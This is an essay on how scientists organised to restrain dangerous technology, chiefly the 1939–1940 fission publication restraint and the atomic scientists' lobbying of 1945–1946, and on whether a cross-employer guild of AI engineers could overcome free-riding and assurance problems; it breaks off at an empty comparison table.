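# How scientists and engineers have organised to restrain dangerous technology, and what carries over to a guild of AI engineers

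## What a professional body is and why restraint needs one

Since 1939 scientists and engineers have repeatedly tried to restrain a technology they were building. That year the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish results on nuclear fission. Molecular biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 American nuclear operators began to inspect one another's plants. Some of these efforts began with a few people writing letters. Others worked through a professional body, which is an organisation of people who share an occupation. Such a body claims to speak for the occupation, set its standards or discipline its members.

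People who build advanced AI are now in a similar position. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities could soon outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories, who included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, because each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They did not promise to stop their own work.

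If so many of the people building a technology think it is dangerous, why can't they stop? Would a guild of AI engineers help, if it spanned employers and could set and enforce limits on the work?

### What one refusal achieves

A collective-action problem is a situation in which all would gain from joint restraint but each is tempted, or afraid, not to take part. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that 100 engineers can build a certain system and that all of them think it dangerous. Each values a halt to the project at 10 points. Refusing to work costs the person who refuses 4 points in pay and prospects. The employer can find substitutes for as many as 59 of them, so the project halts only if at least 60 refuse. Each engineer then faces these payoffs:

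| How many of the other 99 refuse | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from working on |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | −4 | 0 |
| exactly 59 | 6 | 0 |
| 60 or more | 6 | 10 |

Each engineer ends up with 6 points if all 100 refuse and 0 if nobody does, so the whole group prefers a joint refusal. It may still not happen, because an engineer who refuses alone loses 4 points, the employer hires someone else, and the project goes ahead. Only in the middle row does one person's choice decide whether the project proceeds, and in a group of 100 nobody can count on being in that situation.

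A lot depends on whether the threshold is really 60. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed the early successes of AI staff to a shared culture and high demand for scarce talent. Scarcity lowers the threshold, and who leaves may matter more than how many. An engineer concluded in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that management might listen if a few hard-to-replace people were ready to quit. Competition between laboratories raises the threshold, because if the entire staff of one walked out, its rivals would carry on. The refusers would therefore have to come from every serious developer, which is the main argument for a body whose members work for different employers.

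Companies face much the same incentives among themselves. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how a company that spends less on safety to move faster gives its rivals a reason to do the same. It lists five factors that make cooperation more likely. Two of them appear in the table: a small loss for anyone who cooperates alone (here 4 points) and a small gain from not reciprocating (here the difference between 10 and 6). The other three are trust, large shared gains from cooperation and large shared losses from its failure.

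### Free riding and the assurance problem

In the bottom row, an engineer does best by continuing to work, because colleagues have halted the project and made everyone safer, while the engineer who stayed has kept the salary. This is free riding, enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without bearing its cost. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea to David Hume, among others. Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, since each sees that backing out ends the project, but that a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

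The economist Mancur Olson turned this into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest unless they are forced to or receive a separate benefit for taking part. He thought this held even when everyone agreed on the goal and the method. That is too strong as a description of how people behave. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000), who called it the "zero contribution thesis", had studied groups that look after shared natural resources without state regulation or private ownership. But she added that making the rules that induce people to contribute is a further problem, because somebody has to draft and police them, and the others benefit whether or not they help.

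Now suppose these engineers would be ashamed to keep working after most of their colleagues had walked out, and that this shame lowers the payoff in the bottom right of the table from 10 to 5. Each engineer now does better by refusing if enough others refuse, and by working otherwise. Nobody wants to free ride any more, but all 100 may still keep working because each is waiting for the rest. This is an assurance problem, in which each person would join if sure that enough others would. Heckathorn (1996), citing earlier work on trade unions, noted that members who expect a poor turnout stay away, which can make the expectation come true.

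Let *p* be the chance that at least 60 others refuse, and ignore the unlikely middle row. Refusing is worth 6*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 4, and continuing to work is worth 5*p*, so refusing is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.8. A group whose members all want to stop will therefore carry on if each member thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that enough others will refuse.

Free riders need a reason to contribute, which in practice means enforcement through fines, expulsion, loss of a licence, or benefits that only members get. People with an assurance problem need credible information about one another. *Institutions and the Free Rider* suggests that institutions arise partly to meet this need, since people who depend on each other's choices benefit from something that coordinates their expectations.

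One way to do this is a conditional pledge, a promise that takes effect only when a stated number of others have made it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one for AI staff. Signatories would stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of each frontier laboratory signed. In the example, such a pledge removes the 4-point loss, because nobody walks out until enough people have signed. Signing is then worth 6*p* and not signing 5*p*, so an engineer should sign whatever the odds.

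The pledge does much less to prevent free riding. An engineer who feels no shame compares 6*p* with 10*p* and leaves the signing to others. Requiring all 100 engineers to sign would prevent this, since every signature would be needed, but then a single engineer who does not share the worry could block the pledge.

Enforcement also doesn't always remove the need for assurance. A fine of 5 points on anyone who keeps working during a successful refusal has the same effect as shame, and still leaves people waiting for each other. A fine that applies however many people refuse is stronger, because working on is then worth −5 in the top row, against −4 for refusing, and the engineer refuses no matter what anyone else does. States can impose penalties like that, but voluntary bodies mostly cannot.

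AI developers' own remarks point to both problems. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) records an interviewer at Davos that January asking Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, which closely fits the description of an assurance problem. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was confident that he and Hassabis could work out the competition between them, but he was less sure about rival states. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he called it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. He was worried that those states would defect, and a pledge would not have reassured him.

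Such statements are weak evidence, because saying "I would stop if everyone did" carries no risk, and a person who meant to free ride would say it too. Signing an open letter carries a little more risk. When Google and OpenAI staff jointly opposed some military uses of AI in early 2026, their letter described government pressure as an attempt to divide the companies and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

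*Pacing the Frontier* supplied the same kind of information on a larger scale. But its wording let people sign even if they thought it too early to slow anything down, as Zvi pointed out approvingly in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signature count is therefore weak evidence of who would walk out. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir posted on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Nearly a quarter thus withheld their names from a fairly mild request, presumably because some of them expected to suffer for signing it.

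### Five kinds of organisation

Several sorts of organisation claim to act for a profession or an industry, and they have very different means of changing what anyone does.

| Kind | Who belongs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Learned society | Researchers in a field | Publish journals, run conferences, confer standing |
| Licensing board | Appointed members, often from the profession | Decide who may lawfully practise |
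| Trade union | Employees | Bargain with employers, call strikes |
| Campaigning federation | Scientists and others who share a cause | Publicise, advise, lobby |
| Industry association | Firms | Set standards for member firms, lobby, sometimes inspect |

Real organisations mix these. Olson argued that American college professors had never acquired anything like the political power of the American Medical Association (AMA) because they kept apart functions that the AMA combined. The AMA lobbied, but it also helped members to defend malpractice suits and published a journal that, in one Michigan survey, 89 per cent of doctors received. Professors got their journals from separate learned societies, so they had less reason to join the association that lobbied for them. On this account, political power is a by-product of services that people would want anyway, or of compulsion. Many American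 states, for example, required every practising lawyer to join the state bar association.

If Olson is right, a guild that only campaigned for slower AI would stay small. To grow, it would also have to offer engineers something like legal defence or insurance. But a body that grows strong by protecting its members' livelihoods may use that strength to protect them further, rather than to restrain AI. Olson cites a Denver councilman who complained in 1945 that nobody could touch the AMA, after it had blocked the city's programme for a public hospital.

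Firms organise more easily than individuals, because an industry often contains only a few firms. There are few frontier laboratories and thousands of engineers, so Olson's theory predicts that the laboratories will form an effective association well before the engineers form an effective guild. Hassabis has already proposed a similar body, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). It would be funded by the industry and modelled on the one that polices Wall Street, and laboratories would at first voluntarily submit models to it up to 30 days before release. Its rules would apply to companies and their models, not to individual engineers as a guild's would.

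A guild would need a learned society's expertise to write technical standards, a union's ability to withdraw labour and to defend a member who refuses an order, and at least part of a licensing board's power to bar people from the work. It would also want a campaigning federation's public voice, which is the easiest of these to acquire. It would have little existing union membership to build on, since only 1.3 per cent of workers in American professional and technical services belong to a union, according to IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too*.

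Licensing requires a legislature to act. *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), by the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, proposes a statute under which only licensed engineers could build AI, partly so that they could cite their professional standards when an employer told them to cut corners. Competition law may also prevent a professional body from halting development. American courts have sometimes been lenient towards professional self-regulation, but one of the conditions listed in LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* is that the rules must not directly affect price or output, and a halt plainly affects output.

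Even with all these powers, a guild might not favour restraint. BCS (2023), the British professional body for computing, drew attention to a paper by its advisory group arguing that an attempt to halt AI development would not work, because not every country or organisation would obey. A body can understand the collective-action problem and still conclude that there is no point in trying.

### Three questions to ask of each case

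To judge whether any of these bodies restrained a technology, we need to ask what power it held, what changed after it acted, and what would probably have happened without it. Accounts of these bodies tend to omit the last question.

In April 2018, by Belfield's account, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. They had no formal power, though they would have been expensive to replace. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. But *AI worker power is near its peak* notes that Palantir, another technology company, took it over, and Maven later became the Pentagon's route for using Anthropic's AI in classified settings. The protest changed which company did the work but didn't stop it. Belfield thought it might also have complicated relations between the US military and technology firms for a long time,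 which is possible but harder to check.

In another of Belfield's cases, also from 2018, 50 signatories boycotted KAIST, a South Korean research university, over a suspected link to autonomous weapons. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. If it had never intended to, the boycott achieved little beyond that public statement.

There are too few cases for a useful comparison. They differ in features that could each explain the result alone: whether a war was on, whether the government wanted the technology, how many employers there were, how much the equipment cost, and how close a rival state was. Even if each feature were yes-or-no, the five would allow 32 combinations, which is probably more than the number of well-documented cases. That leaves weaker evidence, such as whether someone else picked up the abandoned work and what the decision-makers wrote at the time.

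The cases people remember are also a skewed sample. Belfield set out to describe "high-profile" actions and offered them as illustrations. Suppose 100 groups tried to restrain a technology and ten succeeded. If historians write up nine of the ten successes but only nine of the 90 failures, a reader will find 18 cases, half of them successful, when the true rate is one in ten. Some successes also go unrecorded, such as when an engineer quietly talks a manager out of a project, but there are probably many more unrecorded failures.

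## Keeping dangerous results out of print

Scientists who fear what others might do with a discovery can decline to publish it without stopping their work or leaving their jobs. Physicists tried this twice with nuclear fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. Their first attempt, in 1939, collapsed in about nine weeks. The second, in 1940, closed American journals to sensitive fission papers within a few weeks, before the United States was at war.

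### Szilard's appeal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, began to worry about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron could make a nucleus give off two or more neutrons, each of those could do the same, and the process might drive a bomb. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

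News of fission, which reached Szilard in New York in January 1939, gave him a better candidate for a chain reaction. Whether the reaction could sustain itself depended on how many neutrons each fission released. On average, at least one had to split another nucleus, and neutrons easily escape or are absorbed by other atoms. If each fission released two neutrons, the reaction could lose at most half of them. At 2.5, roughly the modern figure, it could lose 60 per cent, and at 3.5 just over 70 per cent.

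On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris group he believed was working on fission. He warned that bombs might be possible and said he might cable later to suggest withholding results. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. Fermi had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the subject with him. No cable came, so the Paris group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

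Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had just found the same thing and estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the work back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the group heard about the Paris paper, Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons.

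On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full proposal. Laboratories would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. Szilard's circle also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*.

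The Paris group replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. On 22 April, *Nature* published their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper prompted a British physicist to warn his government, and two separate groups of German physicists wrote to theirs. By the end of the month, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

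Withholding the measurement might have delayed this by some months, but probably not by years. The idea of a chain reaction was certain to spread. Ord notes that after learning of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently, within about a week of one another. The measurement was harder, and Weart knew of only two groups attempting it at the time.

### Why Paris refused

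Joliot-Curie's colleagues later gave Weart several reasons. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If someone else published first, the Paris group would lose the credit and perhaps the money for research on nuclear power. This worry grew after a press report wrongly credited the Washington group with the discovery in February, when that group had seen only a few late neutrons that could not sustain a chain reaction.

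This is largely an assurance problem, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the scheme more believable. But better assurance might not have been enough, because Joliot-Curie also disliked secrecy on principle and his group expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway.

In answer to the free-riding problem, Szilard argued that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join in the secrecy, because Columbia could read his results while he could not read Columbia's. Nobody tested this. After the French refusal, George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist whom the group had asked to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless.

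### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued to publish. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who would give up publications they needed for their careers. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of the committee's rare meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

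Szilard had already started with a paper of his own, and that spring he pressed other physicists to hold back theirs. The table shows what happened to five important results from 1939 and 1940:

| Result | What it offered a bomb builder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per fission (Paris and Columbia, spring 1939) | Evidence that a chain reaction was possible | In print by April 1939 |
| Reactor calculations (Szilard, February 1940) | Reason to think a reactor would work | Held back |
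| Neutron absorption in carbon (Anderson and Fermi, spring 1940) | A cheap material from which to build the reactor | Held back |
| New element from uranium-238 (Turner, May 1940) | A bomb material that a reactor could make, later named plutonium | Held back |
| Discovery of neptunium (McMillan and Abelson, June 1940) | The first step towards plutonium | In print, June 1940 |

The neptunium paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Its authors had published it without connecting their work with fission, not in defiance of anyone. Louis Turner's paper would have shown them the connection, but Szilard had persuaded him to delay it. Authors could not judge the danger of their own results when the information they needed was secret, so someone had to read every paper.

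Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, took on that job in June. He chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and on his own initiative wrote to journal editors to propose a review system, which they accepted. They would send him papers on fission before publication, and his committee would circulate them by post for comment, release the harmless ones, and let a limited number of researchers read the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

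Two advantages that Szilard's group lacked in 1939 look more important to Breit's success than his promise of later credit. He wrote from an established national body, which could decide individual cases. He also needed only American journals, because the countries at war were already silent and Joliot-Curie's closest collaborators had fled to England. Weisskopf's cable had offered much the same credit a year earlier, and Szilard's group had also approached the main American editor in 1939. The German army was overrunning France as Breit wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told him that he would have opposed the plan six months before but now felt "essentially on a war basis". Because the committee started during the war, it is hard to say how much it could have done in peacetime.

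The arrangement grew beyond what its founders had intended. Glenn Seaborg's group in California submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium, but the details were not published until after the war (Inference, 2021). The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace that individual restraint became screening by journals, then civilian government secrecy and, by 1943, military secrecy (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). The people who set up the early stages expected them to be temporary. Many of the atomic scientists later campaigned against secrecy, arguing that there was "no secret to be kept" (quoted in Physics Today, *A tale of openness and secrecy*).

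### Did silence about graphite mislead Germany?

The strongest claim made for the effort concerns carbon. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. Physicists express absorption as an area, called a cross-section, like the size of a target. For carbon, the convenient unit is the millibarn, or 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres.

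In spring 1940 Herbert Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption at 3.0 millibarns. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but this time Pegram backed Szilard. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe put the figure at about 7.5 millibarns, just below the limit of 7.8 above which a colleague had calculated that a reactor would fail. The German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Weart argues that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

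That is right only if German scientists would have noticed the number, believed it and obtained graphite pure enough to use it. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute that they could have obtained the graphite. Bothe did blame carbon for absorbing neutrons that boron impurities were absorbing. But by their recalculation, his graphite as a whole had an absorption cross-section of about 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the purified graphite that took the first American reactor to a chain reaction. Bothe's graphite contained more boron than any in Fermi's experiments, and the gas treatment that could have removed it did not exist until 1947.

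The dates also count against Weart's argument. Germany's best graphite came from imported American petroleum coke, and those imports stopped in January 1940, before Anderson and Fermi had a result to hide. Another German physicist found the boron in 1941. In February 1942 an army review acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite because German industry could not make it any purer. The army therefore knew the main thing it would have learned from the American paper.

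Even the Americans only just managed a self-sustaining chain reaction. In May 1942, each fission in a test assembly in Chicago led to an average of 0.995 more. They got past 1 that December with unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania and the government's highest production priority.

Ord still treats the German mismeasurement as an important stumbling block, but he also reports that Soviet physicists published graphite's properties as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that apparently none of the countries that could have used the information noticed. This complicates the case for secrecy. Park and colleagues make the stronger argument about graphite. Secrecy may have removed a small chance that Germany would look for purer material sooner, but it probably did not decide the outcome. It also hindered allies, since British scientists were wrong about carbon too until the Americans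 told them.

Katja Grace, who studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research group, similarly concluded that the whole campaign probably slowed the German project in expectation. But according to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), she thought this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Germany's failure also doesn't show that secrecy kept it ignorant. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) points out that German officials could have had information and not believed it, or not passed it to the right people.

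### The silence that Flerov noticed

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wanted his country to resume nuclear research, which had stopped after the German invasion, but could not persuade his colleagues. Then he found that American journals were no longer printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret programme, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

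His letter may have had little effect. Reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet project in The New York Review of Books, Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, doubted whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. It is not clear that Stalin even saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet intelligence had better evidence. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway explains that a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, nearly a year before Stalin ordered research to resume. Still, Flerov reached his conclusion without help from spies, and Ord doubts that the Americans had any realistic way to prevent that.

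Screening by topic can also miss papers that would help someone build a weapon. Peierls wrote a paper on calculating critical mass, the amount of material that a chain reaction needs. He wondered whether he should publish it, but did so in a British mathematical journal. Holloway describes how two Soviet physicists then used the paper to work out that a bomb might take only 10 kilograms.

### From GPT-2 to closed laboratories

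In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with fluent text. The company withheld the full version, saying people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, then released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had released a replica. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

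The staged release gave researchers some time to study the risks, but it could not have worked for long. OpenAI had withheld the trained model while telling everyone that the method worked. Ord counts the bomb's feasibility among its most important secrets, because governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might prove impossible. AI also had no equivalent of Breit's editors, because anyone can post a model online. When American government advisers wanted details cut from two papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011, they could ask the journals.

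Frontier laboratories have since become much more secretive. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some strategically important papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. The large American developers still publish safety tests, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 also required them to publish their safety plans, but let them black out passages to protect trade secrets or public safety.

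In 1939 competition pushed physicists to publish, because credit and funding went to whoever was first. AI companies can profit from keeping a method secret, so nobody has to persuade them to do it. But they have a motive to hide any valuable method, dangerous or not, and that can include techniques that would make rivals' models safer. Some competitors also gain by publishing. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its training method.

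Breit's committee passed withheld papers among physicists at different institutions, who could check them and notice connections that the authors had missed. Companies that keep their results secret have no such arrangement with their rivals. A guild could offer one only if competing laboratories let its reviewers read their unpublished work, and a company whose lead depends on that work has little reason to agree.

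## Advising and lobbying government: the atomic scientists, 1945 to 1954

By 1945 the army controlled what American fission researchers could publish, and those who feared the bomb had to persuade the government that was paying for it. That summer they secretly advised against dropping it on Japan without warning, with no visible effect. In the autumn they campaigned in public with much more success, helping to defeat a bill the War Department had drafted and to put atomic energy under a civilian commission. They also wanted less secrecy and an international agreement on the bomb, but got neither.

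### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton reported this to the staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the army's Manhattan Project. The laboratory's main task had been to show that a chain reaction and plutonium production were possible, and the centre of the work had since moved elsewhere. This left the Chicago scientists with little work they could refuse to do. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that it also gave them time for second thoughts.

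By 11 June seven of them, including Szilard and Seaborg, had written a reply, with James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, as chair. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940 and their country very probably had uranium. A larger stockpile would not protect American cities from a surprise attack. Protecting them would require either an international agreement with real controls or scattering the country's industry and population. But other countries would hardly trust an offer to ban the bomb from a government that had built it in secret and used it without warning.

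The group therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

All this assumed that an agreement was possible. If it wasn't, the group thought even a demonstration should probably wait, because other countries would start racing once they knew the bomb worked. The case for a demonstration therefore rested on a guess about Soviet intentions, which the seven scientists had no special knowledge of. But their estimate that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start was about right, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

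Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, lied that Stimson was away, so Franck gave the report to an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the group had ignored the lives using the bomb would probably save. He added that if nobody used it in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

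The government also had a panel of scientific advisers, whose members included Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945*, they wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They also said they had no special competence in the political and military problems that the bomb raised. The panel was mainly considering how to end the war, while Franck's group was considering how to prevent an arms race after it. A demonstration might have helped prevent an arms race even if it had not ended the war.

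### Szilard's petition

Szilard next tried to reach President Truman. His petition of 3 July, signed by 59 people in Chicago, asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks in the current phase of the war. He then softened it to attract more support, as a note to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* explains. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

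The weaker wording brought the Chicago total to 70 signatures, a gain of only 11. Twenty of the 70 signers had "junior" or "research assistant" in their job titles. Only two of the seven members of Franck's group signed, Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson. Another 67 people signed the petition at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee.

Neither Truman nor Stimson saw Szilard's petition before Hiroshima. When the authorities suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, Szilard had guessed that a test was near and that he could no longer dissuade the government, according to a recollection quoted in a memoir article hosted by Indiana University. He still wanted scientists to be on record. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he pointed out that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although Germans who protested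 had risked their lives.

His colleagues also ran risks, though smaller ones. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, was looking for evidence against Szilard while the petition circulated. Two later lists in the project's files sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

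Delivering the petition promptly would probably not have made a difference. The Interim Committee had already made its recommendation, and Truman's most eminent scientific advisers supported military use. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. The terms were less detailed than Szilard wanted, but Truman could have read the petition and believed he had largely met its condition.

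Secrecy also prevented the scientists from appealing to anyone outside the project. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, remembered feeling that "we were surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

### The May-Johnson bill

After Hiroshima, scientists formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. They stayed fairly quiet for two months because the War Department had asked them to. On 3 October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill on the future of atomic energy, with Truman's support.

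The bill provided for a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. They would control uranium ores, production plants, patents and technical information, and have power over any research involving fission. Anyone who broke the security rules could face ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, or 30 years and $300,000 for passing on information with intent to harm the country.

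Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004) sets out the objections, drawing heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the standard history of the movement. Scientists feared that officers would take the top posts and that wartime secrecy would become permanent. They also complained that the bill ignored peaceful uses and the possibility of an international agreement. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, thought a foreign scientist who read the bill would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

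Drueding doesn't think the bill was an overt attempt to gain military control, since it allowed officers in the top posts but didn't require them. But the commission's powers were so broad that much depended on who ran it. Oppenheimer conceded this in Congress while defending the bill. "You could do almost anything under that bill," he said, adding that he didn't know whether it would produce a wise commission.

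Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had signed a telegram endorsing the bill on 11 October. Compton, the fourth member of their panel, did not sign and later testified against the bill's security provisions. But he also disliked the younger scientists' lobbying, and complained privately that "some of our scientific boys" had confused the issue. Herbert Anderson, who had measured carbon's neutron absorption with Fermi, wrote that his confidence in the leaders was shaken and that he believed "these worthy men were duped". According to an unsubstantiated rumour, Groves had described the bill to them without mentioning the possibility of military control.

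Attitudes at each site depended partly on how it had been run during the war. Scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge distrusted the army, which had strictly limited what they could know about one another's work. Oppenheimer had insisted on open discussion inside Los Alamos, so his staff were more willing to believe him when he said that he was improving the bill behind the scenes and that public opposition would interfere. Senior scientists also risked losing their access to officials if they protested, while their juniors had no such access. Of the 23 delegates at the movement's Washington office that November, only six were 35 or older.

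Briggle's *Federation of American Scientists* reports that about 3,000 scientists, a minority of the American profession, joined the wider movement, and that roughly 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported the aims of the movement's main organisation. Szilard's petition had drawn only 137 signatures at Chicago and Oak Ridge in July, but the comparison is unfair because he had to circulate it secretly in wartime. Still, the bill threatened scientists with prison over their ordinary work, which fits Olson's view that people organise more readily when they have a personal stake.

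### An office and one secretary

May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard only from the bill's supporters. The scientists' protests won them a second day, on 18 October, when Szilard and Anderson testified. By the end of the month, delegates from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It had a small office and one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

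The federation's main asset was people who could explain the bomb. Scientists at the four main sites agreed to send representatives to meet senators three times a week, according to a history by the science writer Daniel Garisto for the American Physical Society. Members of the new Senate committee on atomic energy, chaired by Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics from the scientists. The physicist Edward Condon, an ally of the movement, advised the committee.

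The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, backed civilian control and brought it the support of voters. The Chicago association enlisted a law professor, Edward Levi, to criticise the bill. Scientists spoke on the radio and to citizens' groups, wrote for magazines such as *Life*, and produced a book, *One World or None*. Albert Einstein chaired a separate committee that raised money.

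Rabinowitch also asked the army to release the Franck Report, as part of the campaign for a civilian law. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that the censors cut political passages as well as technical ones. In one deleted sentence, parts of which are hard to read, the scientists feared that using the bomb without warning might lead other nations "to regard us as a nascent Germany".

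### What the McMahon Act changed

Truman had withdrawn his support for the May-Johnson bill by the end of November. On 20 December McMahon introduced a replacement that gave civilians control and encouraged the spread of scientific information. If Congress had passed it in that form, the scientists would have won nearly everything they wanted at home.

In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. According to *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013), Groves leaked the story to the press, although he had never given the Canadians anything he considered really important. McMahon's committee then added strict secrecy rules and a formal role for the military to the atomic energy bill, and the House added further penalties. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

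| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|
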